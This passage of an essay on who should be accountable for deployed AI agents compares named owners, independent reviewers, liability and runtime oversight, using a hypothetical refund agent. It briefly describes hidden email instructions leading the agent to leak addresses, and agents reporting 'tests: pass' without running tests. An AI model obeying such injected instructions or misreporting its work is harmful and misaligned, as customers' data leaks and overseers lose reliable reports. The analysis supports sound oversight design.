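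Before deploying a high-impact use of AI, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. A reviewer from the agency who did not help develop the AI then checks the assessment for gaps. The person accepting the risk receives the reviewer's comments and must sign. This improves on the retailer's process because someone signs for the risk as a whole after seeing the objections. OMB encourages agencies to have the risk accepted by the official responsible for the outcome the AI is meant to serve, so here too the person who owns the risk is the one responsible for the work. If a high-impact use does not meet the minimum practices, the agency must safely stop using it.

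Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular system, but must explain in writing why following it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, must report each new waiver to OMB within 30 days, and must certify every waiver each year. The agency also has 30 days to tell OMB when the officer's post changes hands or becomes vacant. The memorandum does not require this notice for the officials who sign for individual uses, although they are the ones who accepted the risk.

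These requirements apply only if an agency classifies a use as high-impact. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that when the minimum practices fell due in April 2026, the Department of Energy reclassified two deployed uses as not high-impact, including Microsoft's office assistant Copilot, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These classifications may well have been fair, but they removed the requirement for a risk signature. Waivers were rare. In one, the chief AI officer waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

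In August 2026 the federal personnel office advised agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants is generally not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) explains that this classification depends partly on an official independently reviewing the evidence and the AI's reasoning before adopting its work. That official owns the decision about an individual applicant, but under this reading the memorandum does not require anybody to sign for the decision to use the AI on every applicant.

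## The case for shared approval with independent reviewers

If the retailer names an owner for the refund agent, the obvious candidate is the head of customer service, who runs refunds and asked for the agent. Supporters of shared approval don't want to rely on her judgement alone, so they would add at least one independent reviewer who does not report to her.

### Why one judgement may not be enough

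When the head of customer service is the named owner, she hears mostly from a supplier that wants the sale and a project team that wants to launch. Supporters of this arrangement compare her to a judge who relies on expert witnesses, but a judge hears two sides, whose lawyers look for weaknesses in each other's evidence. If nobody has told the head of customer service about prompt injection, she is unlikely to ask whether anyone tested for it. Security staff know about such attacks, and lawyers know what a leak of addresses could cost. Supporters of shared approval want these people to examine the same file and question one another, although experiments are needed to show whether groups pool what their members know.

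The sponsor also wants the project to go ahead, so she can judge it too kindly even if she is honest. Suppose the agent handles 98% of the test requests correctly. That looks like success to her because she has promised the board savings. Someone with no savings to deliver is more likely to ask what the agent did in the other 2%, and whether any of the test emails came from people trying to cheat it.

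Even a careful owner with no stake in the project will miss some flaws, and if nobody checks her work, the agent will be deployed with them. Suppose she misses one serious flaw in five, and so does a reviewer. If their mistakes are unrelated, they both miss 1/5 × 1/5 of the flaws, or one in 25. Now suppose they both rely on the supplier's test report, and half of the flaws each of them misses are missing from that report. They both miss about one flaw in nine. These rates are invented, but the example shows why a reviewer needs her own evidence as well as her own reporting line. The calculation also assumes that neither person works less carefully because the other is checking too, which may be too optimistic.

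### How the three lines model divides the work

Many organisations arrange this kind of checking according to the *three lines model*. As Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026) recounts, Britain's financial regulator noted in 2003 that many firms already used a version of it. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association, later popularised it worldwide. The first line is the managers who deliver a product or service and manage its risks. The second line is specialists in matters such as compliance and security, who support, monitor and challenge those managers. The third line is internal audit, which examines whether the organisation's governance and risk management work and answers to the board.

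At the retailer, the head of customer service would propose the refund agent and manage its risks, while the legal and security departments would challenge her claims. Internal audit is not on the retailer's list of approvers, and under this model it shouldn't be. The IIA keeps internal auditors out of management decisions so that they don't audit their own work. They would check the approvals later, perhaps by picking ten approved agents and asking whether any reviewer's objection had changed a permission.

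The IIA describes the specialists as "never fully independent" of management, whatever their reporting lines. They are part of management because their advice feeds into its decisions. A company can still give them more independence by having a chief risk officer report directly to the board, which some financial regulators require.

In July 2026 the IIA replaced its earlier paper with a statement written mainly for boards, published in its *Statements of Position*. Mims (2026) says in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure is the same. Marks, a governance specialist, complains in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines* that the new description of the model's specialists could fit almost any expert in a company. Information security, for example, runs some controls itself and advises other departments on theirs.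 Marks also asks which decision by a board or senior manager the model would change.

His question fairly applies to the retailer. Under the model, the head of customer service is responsible for managing the risk, but the model doesn't specify whether she can launch the agent over the legal department's objection. Protecht, which sells risk management software, proposes a clearer division in which managers make decisions, specialists improve them, and auditors check how managers make them. Under that division, the specialists can object, but the manager decides.

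A company can also have all three groups and still fail to combine their findings. The IIA's *Tone at the Top* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals by Wolters Kluwer, which sells audit software. In the survey, 60% of organisations had not started to integrate their reviewers' work or were at an early stage, and only 9% had a mature system for it. Without such a system, the flaw in the refund agent's 500-euro limit could easily go uncorrected.

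### How banks validate models

Banks have a more demanding form of independent review for their quantitative models, such as formulas that estimate how likely a borrower is to default. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance called SR 11-7. Its central idea was *effective challenge*, meaning criticism from people with the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed. Business units owned their models and the resulting risks, but control staff were supposed to have the authority to restrict a model's use.

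The agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) now describes how validation works. Validators first examine the model's design, including its assumptions, data and developers' tests. They then compare its output with actual outcomes, such as predicted defaults with real ones. They record the model's limitations and assess whether it needs changes. Validation generally happens before the bank first uses the model, and monitoring continues afterwards. If an urgent business need forces the bank to start early, it should tell the people affected about the model's limitations, and it can restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely. Banks should also validate models they buy, even when the supplier keeps the code or data secret.

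A validator could do much of this for the refund agent. She could run the agent several times on each of 2,000 requests that clerks have already settled, because it may not act the same way twice, and compare its refunds with theirs. She could also test it on emails containing hidden instructions. If the retailer insisted on launching before Christmas, she could propose limiting the agent to refunds of 20 euros until she had finished.

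The new guidance still calls for effective challenge from experts with enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to bring about changes. But it is softer than its predecessor, SR 11-7. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not issue supervisory criticism solely because a bank ignores it. They also write that the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank organises its risk function. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports industry complaints that SR 11-7 was being applied more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks.

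Orrick notes that SR 11-7 led banks to invest heavily in regular validation, documentation and special organisational structures. Banks have therefore shown that large companies can routinely run independent reviews. Their spending is weaker evidence that review prevents failures, since a bank can thoroughly document a bad model.

A footnote in the April guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists this exclusion among the main changes. Banks are supposed to choose suitable controls for these systems through their existing risk management. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves banks to work out much of the problem themselves. The agencies had some reason for caution, because comparing predictions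 with outcomes suits a single estimate better than a long chain of actions. Still, it is odd that the guidance covers validating a model that scores a loan application but not an agent that emails the applicant and pays out the money.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, set out a plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. By the end of the year, state and federal supervisors had also written new material for their examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use to inspect AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

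In November the OCC (2026) issued a framework that applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. It advises examiners to look at what an agent could do wrong rather than how sophisticated it is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation.

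Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that a bank's board and senior managers may identify accountable executives and owners for each use, and that someone may have the authority to approve a use at important stages. These steps are optional because the OCC sets no new expectations or enforceable requirements for banks, although their existing legal obligations still apply. A federal examiner can therefore ask who independently checked an agent, but neither the April guidance nor the November framework requires such a check.

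### Advising, vetoing and deciding

A company that wants independent review has to choose how much power to give the reviewer. Suppose the retailer hires a risk officer who reports to the board. She finds that the refund agent could pay out 1.5 million euros a day and email private data to strangers. She asks for a daily cap of 20,000 euros and a rule that the agent may write only to the email address on the order. The head of customer service accepts the cap but rejects the address rule, because many customers write from a different account and she wants to launch before Christmas.

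If the risk officer can only advise, the agent launches without the address rule. Suppose a stranger then uses it to obtain other customers' addresses. The board has the officer's written warning, and the head of customer service has to explain why she went ahead anyway. She may have had a good reason. The warning makes her decision much easier to judge and may have made her think harder, but it didn't keep the addresses private.

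OpenAI uses an advisory body of this kind for its most capable models. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards against severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, are good enough, and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. Only the board can reverse that decision. The advisers are OpenAI's own leaders, so they ultimately work for the executive they advise. The reviewer under the US rules for high-impact federal uses of AI also has only an advisory role.

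If the risk officer has a veto, the agent can't launch until the head of customer service accepts the address rule or persuades her that it is unnecessary. The risk officer can't launch the agent herself or decide that the savings justify the risk. Her veto protects customers from the owner's mistakes, but she can also wrongly block a sound agent. If she and the owner each wrongly reject one sound agent in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, requiring both to agree blocks 19 sound agents in every hundred. The risk officer also has a reason to be too cautious. The board will question her after a leak, but it probably won't ask her about customers who waited an extra three weeks for their money. If she is also slow, departments facing a deadline may start to bypass her, as EY's September survey suggests.

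If the risk officer decides, she becomes the named owner, whatever her job title. The head of customer service now needs her approval, and so has a reason to present the favourable test results and leave out the rest. The risk officer also loses some of her independence. If the agent starts leaking addresses, she can't report the problem without admitting that her own approval may have been wrong. The retailer would then need someone else to review her decision.

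If the AI committee makes the decision instead, members who voted against the agent can disown the result, and those who voted for it can point to the majority. The board could still hold the committee accountable as a group, as Bovens allows for small groups such as cabinets, but only if the members accept before the vote that they will all answer for the outcome.

### Whether a reviewer can overrule the owner

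The main objection to shared approval is that committees deliberate but don't take responsibility for their decisions, as the Slaw columnist argued. If the retailer only adds an eighth approver to its seven, the board still has no single person to question about the decision to let the agent run.

Supporters of shared approval can reply that a company can share the review without sharing the decision. Security, legal and finance examine the agent, the risk officer combines their findings with her own tests, and one person decides and answers for the result. This is a good reply, but it concedes most of the disagreement. If the reviewers can only advise, this is what supporters of a named owner already wanted, since they expected other departments to advise the owner. The two sides might still disagree about how many reviewers to pay for.

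The two sides would still disagree about whether a reviewer should be able to stop a deployment against the owner's will. Supporters of a single owner worry that a veto gives the owner an excuse, because after a leak she can point out that the risk officer could have stopped the agent and didn't. Supporters of shared approval answer that the owner can be accountable for running the agent and the risk officer for the quality of her review. For this to work, the retailer has to make clear in advance that not using the veto doesn't count as approval.

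The case for a veto depends largely on what the agent can do. Dayos's agent resets passwords, and a mistake there is usually easy to fix, so a veto would mostly add delay. The case is much stronger for the refund agent, because nobody can take back a leaked address, and a clear record of who ignored the warning would do little to help the customer.

A company could also let the veto stand unless someone more senior overrules it and becomes the owner, as with an owner's refusal. The retailer's chief executive could then still launch the agent before Christmas, but he would have to hear the risk officer's objection first and answer for any leak himself. The decision would have one owner at any time, and the sponsor would not have the final say on her own project.

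This arrangement works less well if the chief executive wants the launch as much as the sponsor does, for example because he has already promised investors the savings. A risk officer who disagrees with him then needs to be able to take her objection to the board without his permission.

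## The case for relying on the liability of companies and suppliers

A risk officer can take her objection to the company's board, but the customers whose addresses the refund agent might leak have no say. They can't see whether the retailer has a named owner, a reviewer with a veto or only seven signatures. Supporters of the third position think outsiders shouldn't have to find out. They would make the company pay for the harm its agents cause and let it decide how to organize itself internally.

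This position is attractive partly because companies can satisfy rules about internal roles on paper, which is harder to do with a damages award. A regulator who read the refunds manager's name in the retailer's responsibility chart would find nothing wrong with it. Liability also suits companies of every size, since a shop with ten employees has no use for three lines of reviewers and a bank may need more than three. If no governance model is clearly best, as BSI's findings suggest, that is a reason to let companies experiment, provided they pay for the harm caused by experiments that fail.

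Liability also makes the problem of many hands less important, because a court can hold the retailer liable without establishing whose decision caused a leak. The customers then receive money, which an owner's explanation or a reviewer's written warning would not give them.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The economic argument comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent the accident, and nobody wastes money on a more expensive precaution.

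The retailer's risk officer wanted a rule that the agent may write only to the email address on the order. Using invented figures, suppose that without this rule there is a one in ten chance each year of a leak that costs customers 200,000 euros, an average of 20,000 euros a year. The rule would prevent the leak and cost the retailer 3,000 euros a year in staff time. The supplier could prevent the leak with a filter for hidden instructions, which would cost 100,000 euros a year to maintain however many retailers used it. Customers could protect themselves by having every parcel sent to a collection point, but for them the inconvenience would be equivalent to a loss of 50,000 euros a year.

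| Who pays for a leak | What they do | Average yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Nothing, because protecting themselves costs more than the leak | 20,000 euros |
| Retailer | Adopts the address rule | 3,000 euros |
| Supplier with one customer | Pays for leaks, because the filter costs more | 20,000 euros |
| Supplier with 100 such customers | Maintains the filter | 1,000 euros per retailer |

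If leaks cost the retailer nothing, it makes financial sense for the head of customer service to reject the address rule. If the retailer has to pay for leaks, its finance department has a reason to charge the 20,000 euros to her project, which makes the rule look cheap. This incentive doesn't require a law specifying who at the retailer should own the decision.

Once enough retailers use the product, it is better to charge the supplier than the retailer, but legislators rarely have the figures to tell whether enough do. The economist Ronald Coase gave a partial answer in 1960, arguing that two parties who can bargain easily will agree on the cheaper precaution wherever the law puts the cost. For example, the retailer would pay the supplier 1,000 euros for a filter that saves the retailer 3,000. This works only if the retailer knows that the filter is possible and the supplier is willing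 to negotiate.

The kind of liability also matters. Under *negligence* rules, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under *strict liability* it pays even if it was careful. The Institute for Law & AI argues for strict liability for the developers of the most advanced models, so that they focus on making their systems safe rather than on meeting the formal requirements that would keep California's attorney general from winning a case. The same argument applies to the retailer, because under negligence rules its lawyers could present seven signatures as evidence of reasonable care.

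The institute considers the effect on innovation the strongest objection, and replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. The reply is good if a developer also collects most of the benefit of its product. A developer that pays for all the harm but collects only a tenth of the benefit might hold back an agent even if the public would be better off with it.

### What deployers owe

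The best-known case about a deployer involved a chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked it about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that a traveller could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out applications after the trip, and Air Canada refused the refund.

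In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. It ordered the airline to pay CA$650.88 in damages, or CA$812.02 with interest and fees.

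Calabresi would have reached the same result, since Air Canada could correct one chatbot far more easily than every traveller could double-check it. But nobody at the airline had to explain how the chatbot got onto the website. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, and the tribunal could decide the case without asking who had approved it. Moffatt received the money, but whoever had judged the chatbot safe, if anyone had, played no part in the case.

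The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* is a weak precedent. Business Law Today notes that it does not come from a court, and the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in an email, called it a low-level decision that analyses the problem rather superficially. The case also concerned a wrong answer, not an action. If an agent had issued the refund to a stranger, the tribunal would have faced harder questions about who could have foreseen the error.

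California has since turned part of the tribunal's reasoning into a statute. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Under this section, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)*, lists a federation of labour unions among the bill's supporters, and the technology association TechNet and the state Chamber of Commerce as opponents.

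The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". A defendant can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. If the retailer were in California, it could not argue in court that the agent had acted on its own, but it could blame the supplier's update. The statute stops defendants from using the computer as a scapegoat, an excuse Nissenbaum described in 1996, but it doesn't make anyone strictly liable.

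The European Union's AI Act regulates more of what happens inside the company. Under Article 26, a deployer of a *high-risk* system must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The refunds manager lacked much of this. But the oversight duty concerns a system already in use, so a company could fulfil it without anyone having judged whether to deploy the system.

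Deployers don't have to comply yet. These duties would have applied to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, postponed them. The amending law took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include hiring and credit scoring. Other high-risk systems have until 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

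Even then, these duties probably wouldn't apply to the refund agent, because paying refunds isn't on the list. A company that breaks the AI Act pays a fine to the state, and the Act itself gives the customers no claim to compensation.

### What suppliers owe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes suppliers directly liable to people harmed by their defective products. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. A maker that controls its product through updates remains liable for defects that the updates introduce, so a supplier that replaced the refund agent's model could not defend itself by pointing to the version that the retailer had approved. The supplier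 also can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

Even so, the directive would do little for the retailer's customers. It covers death, injury, damaged property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but not purely financial losses or a breach of privacy alone. The fraudulent refunds are the retailer's own loss. Customers whose addresses leaked would have to claim under the General Data Protection Regulation, mainly against the retailer, because it decides how their data is used.

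The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Recent incidents with AI agents have revived the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, including how to assign responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI system and who should answer for harm during testing.

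In the United States, the leading case on suppliers is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs at employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and every one of them rejected him. He sued Workday rather than the employers, claiming that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday argued that employers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. In May 2025 she allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group.

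Neither ruling decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, but they show that a supplier may not be able to escape anti-discrimination law by calling itself a toolmaker if its customers let the tool decide. A refund agent that settles 3,000 requests a day does the job of the company using it in much the same way. However, Mobley relied on employment statutes, and no similar statute covers refunds.

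American suppliers have sometimes also argued in their defence that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the constitution. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* explains that plaintiffs can avoid this defence by treating the output as a product, and that the judge in a case against Character Technologies doubted whether a language model's words are speech. The defence would look even weaker for an agent that pays out money.

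Legislators have changed direction on developers' liability. In 2025 California's successor to a vetoed safety bill dropped the original's liability provisions and instead required developers to publish safety protocols, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The same year, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed to shield developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they had trained their models. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) calls hers the first stand-alone bill to combine such a shield with disclosure. Another federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would apply product liability to AI and let attorneys general and private parties sue over defective design or a failure to warn, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act*.

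By autumn 2026, the newer proposals mostly favoured people harmed by AI. Senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, arguing that it would give companies more reason to stop rogue agents (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). About a week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft that would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue.

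The most ambitious proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which three members of the House of Representatives released as a discussion draft on 2 December 2026. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could keep stronger rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

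If the draft became law, it could bring a third company into the retailer's case, because many suppliers build their agents on a model they rent from a large developer. The developer knows most about how the model responds to hidden instructions but doesn't know about the retailer's 500-euro limit.

### The dispute between deployer and supplier

Suppliers have a strong argument that deployers should bear most of the cost. The deployer chooses what the agent does and what it can access. The supplier can't price a risk that depends on permissions it never sees, and if it had to pay for every customer's choices, careful deployers would subsidise careless ones.

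The retailer can answer that it had to choose those permissions without knowing how often the model obeys instructions hidden in emails, which the supplier has seen both at the retailer and at other customers. The retailer can test the agent from outside, but it can't examine or retrain the model, and the supplier's next update may make those tests out of date.

*Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) draws on interviews with ten people who work on AI governance at companies expanding their use of agents. It reports that regulators want responsibility to lie with the deployer, not the model's vendor. The interviewees said that deployers can find it difficult to oversee every agent and its decisions. Ten interviews can't show how common this difficulty is, and Elsayed and Jones both work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. But if the difficulty is widespread,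 making deployers pay the full cost means holding them liable for harm they may be unable to prevent.

A sensible division would make the company that could have prevented a particular harm liable for it. The retailer should pay if the agent hands out 1.5 million euros in a day, because it could have added a daily cap. The supplier should pay if an untested update makes the agent more likely to follow strangers' instructions. Liability for the leak is harder to assign, because either company could have prevented it, one by restricting the emails and the other by filtering the instructions. The law can at least keep customers out of this dispute by letting them claim the whole amount from either company, which can then try to recover a share from the other.

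Research on software supply chains suggests that companies are not good at making this division themselves. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, interviewed 27 AI engineers about guidelines that asked them to consider how their systems might cause harm. The engineers often didn't think these questions were theirs to answer, or that they could answer them. They built modules that other people would combine into products, and tended to assume the work belonged to the person before or after them in the chain. The retailer's seven approvers made the same kind of assumption about one another, but here it extends across several companies.

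In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh (2023) add that a company often can't see beyond its immediate suppliers and customers, so the retailer may not know which developer's model its supplier uses. These studies describe how engineers think and how the industry is organised, but neither measured whether products from longer supply chains do more harm. A supporter of liability could also accept these findings and argue that engineers think this way because the harm costs their employers so little.

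Contracts often limit suppliers' liability. The contract analysis company TermScout found that 88% of AI suppliers capped their liability, while only 17% gave a warranty that they would comply with regulations, according to figures published by Stanford's CodeX centre in 2025. Caps are also normal for ordinary software, and large customers can negotiate better terms than the standard ones, so the figures don't prove that AI suppliers are unusually evasive. They do suggest that bargaining is not usually as easy as it is in Coase's argument.

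Suppose the retailer pays the supplier 2,500 euros a month and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one month's fee. After a leak, the retailer pays its customers 200,000 euros and recovers 2,500 from the supplier. With a one in ten chance of a leak each year, the supplier expects to lose 250 euros a year per retailer, so it won't spend 1,000 on the filter. The retailer then has to rely on the address rule, which costs three times as much as the filter. The cap doesn't bind the customers, because they never signed the contract, but they would need their own legal claim to recover money from the supplier.

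### Whether the cost reaches the people who decide

Even if a liability rule makes the right company pay, it may not affect the person who decided to deploy the agent. Suppose the retailer pays for the leak two years after launch. The money comes from its shareholders, and by then the head of customer service may have collected her bonus for the savings and moved to another employer. Supporters of liability expect the board to foresee this and either tie her bonus to the agent's record or give the decision to somebody else. Whether managers should also personally pay or face punishment is a separate dispute.

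The surveys found executives disagreeing about who was responsible for their companies' software even though the companies were already liable for most of what it does. The retailer also faced claims under data protection law when its seven departments signed. Supporters could say that AI claims have so far been too rare and too small to get a board's attention, and that an award of CA$812 gives an airline no reason to reorganise. That is plausible, but it makes the case for relying on liability depend on future lawsuits.

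Medicine offers better evidence that an organisation's liability changes what its staff do. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied US military hospitals, where active-duty personnel could not sue over negligent care but their families could. Claims were against the government, so doctors didn't pay the damages. Frakes and Gruber found that being unable to sue reduced spending on a patient's hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to health. Doctors therefore gave more care when a patient could sue the government, but much of the extra care seems to have been unnecessary.

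Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found more support for liability in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022). In five US states that had capped damages for medical malpractice, preventable hospital complications rose after the caps, compared with other states. Together, the two studies make it hard to believe that liability has no effect inside organisations, but they leave open whether it makes people more careful or only more defensive. A company deploying AI agents could respond defensively by requiring more signatures without reviewing the decision more carefully.

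Liability might even discourage the warnings that independent review is supposed to produce. If a customer sued, the risk officer's memo asking for the address rule would be strong evidence against the retailer. A retailer that fears lawsuits may fix the problem, or it may ask her to raise her concerns by phone so that there is no written record.

The incentive is also weaker for small companies, because a company can't lose more than it owns. The economist Steven Shavell called this the *judgment proof problem* in 1986. If the retailer were a small shop with 25,000 euros, a one in ten chance of a leak would cost it 2,500 euros a year on average, however much harm the leak did to customers. The address rule costs 3,000, so the shop would save money by taking the risk. Suppliers can be small too, and an agent lets a company with few assets act on a very large scale.

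Harm that nobody can trace has the same effect. A customer who receives threatening letters may never learn that the refund agent gave out the address. If only one leak in ten led to a successful claim, the retailer would expect to pay 2,000 euros a year and would again skip the rule. The new EU directive addresses part of this problem. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But the customer still has to suspect the retailer before going to court. California's statute does not change the burden of proving causation.

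Insurance is the usual answer for companies that can't pay damages. An insurer can cover a loss larger than the company's assets, and can refuse cover or charge more unless the company takes precautions. The retailer's insurer might insist on the address rule and a daily cap, and unlike the retailer's own reviewers, it would lose money if it approved a bad agent. But a small shop has little reason to buy insurance if it can escape most of the loss by going bankrupt, so legislators would have to make it compulsory.

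Some insurers have begun to work this way. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025, wrote a safety standard for agents and insures companies whose agents pass an audit against it. It is too early to know whether those agents fail less often. Other insurers prefer to avoid the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let them exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies.

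In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers generally do much to make their customers safer, since it is often easier to raise premiums or exclude the risk than to find out which precautions work. To set conditions for the refund agent, an insurer would need to know how often such agents leak data with and without an address rule. The supplier may have those figures, but its contract with the retailer probably doesn't require it to share them.

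## The case for assigning responsibility for the running system

An insurer would need figures from agents already in use, because the retailer's approval file records only what seven departments expected before launch. Supporters of the fourth position object to the file for the same reason. The refund agent settles 3,000 requests a day, or 21,000 in its first week, and nobody who signed the file has seen any of them. These supporters want somebody to be accountable for the agent's behavior from week to week and to have the power to stop it.

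A company could instead have people approve an agent's work one item at a time, and many still want this for changes to live software. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 140 readers and panel members of the technology site VentureBeat. Among those whose companies deploy agents, 32% already let some low-risk changes go live after automated tests alone, and another 24% were building systems to allow it within a year. The combined share, 56%, was down from 75% in July. Different, self-selected people answered each month, so the fall may partly reflect who replied, although the share also fell among respondents with the final say on AI purchases.

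Their caution is understandable, since 61% of respondents whose companies test AI before launch had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. But a company can add agents much faster than people to approve the agents' work.

### When agents produce more than people can check

In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) model this problem in software teams where agents write code, automated checks test it and a person approves each change. They argue that the person who approves a change can be responsible for it only if they have both the authority to put it into effect and the capacity to answer for it. Capacity means being able to work out, in the time available, what the decision is based on, what it does and how it could go wrong. This takes time, attention and access to the code, so even an expert may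 lack capacity if they have only two minutes.

Romanchuk and Bondar write the definition of a *responsibility vacuum* as a formula, in which D is the decision and E is any person or other entity:

Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

The decision occurred, and no E had both authority over it and capacity for it. The model covers only decisions that are irreversible or would have serious consequences if wrong, such as releasing code or making a payment.

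Two rates determine whether a vacuum appears. G is how many decisions needing approval the agents generate in a given period, and H is how many a person can properly verify in that period. Suppose the retailer also uses coding agents to maintain its online shop, and a senior engineer has to approve every change. She has six hours a day for this, and a proper check takes 15 minutes, so H is 24 a day.

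| Changes a day (G) | Time for each if she looks at all of them | Share she can check properly | Engineers needed to check all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 15 minutes | 100% | 1 |
| 50 | 7.2 minutes | 48% | 3 |
| 200 | 1.8 minutes | 12% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 22 seconds | 2.4% | 42 |

At 200 changes a day, the engineer can either glance at all of them or read 24 and approve the other 176 unread. Her name goes on all 200 either way. The retailer could hire eight more engineers to review the rest, but it can go from 200 changes to 1,000 by running more copies of the same agents, and it can't add engineers as easily.

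Romanchuk and Bondar expect the reviewer's work to get worse suddenly rather than gradually. Once G passes some multiple of H, which they call τ, they think she has too little time to understand each change. She then looks only at whether the automated checks passed, and signs. They call this *ritual review*. The company's records won't reveal it, because the entry is the same whether she approved after 15 minutes of reading or after ten seconds.

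If a bad change then breaks the shop's checkout, the board can trace the decision back without finding anyone who understood the change. The engineer points to the checks that passed, but some of those may rely on the agent's report of its own work. Romanchuk and Bondar illustrate this with a few lines of invented code that accept a change if the agent's report contains the words "tests: pass", whether or not anybody ran a test. Telling the engineer to follow the procedure more carefully won't help, because everyone has already followed it.

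Financial markets faced a similar problem earlier. Trading programs came to act faster than anyone could supervise, although firms still assigned responsibility to people. Romanchuk and Bondar recount that regulators responded to failures with controls on the system as a whole, such as circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far, rather than asking a person to approve each trade.

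### Why more automated checks might make it worse

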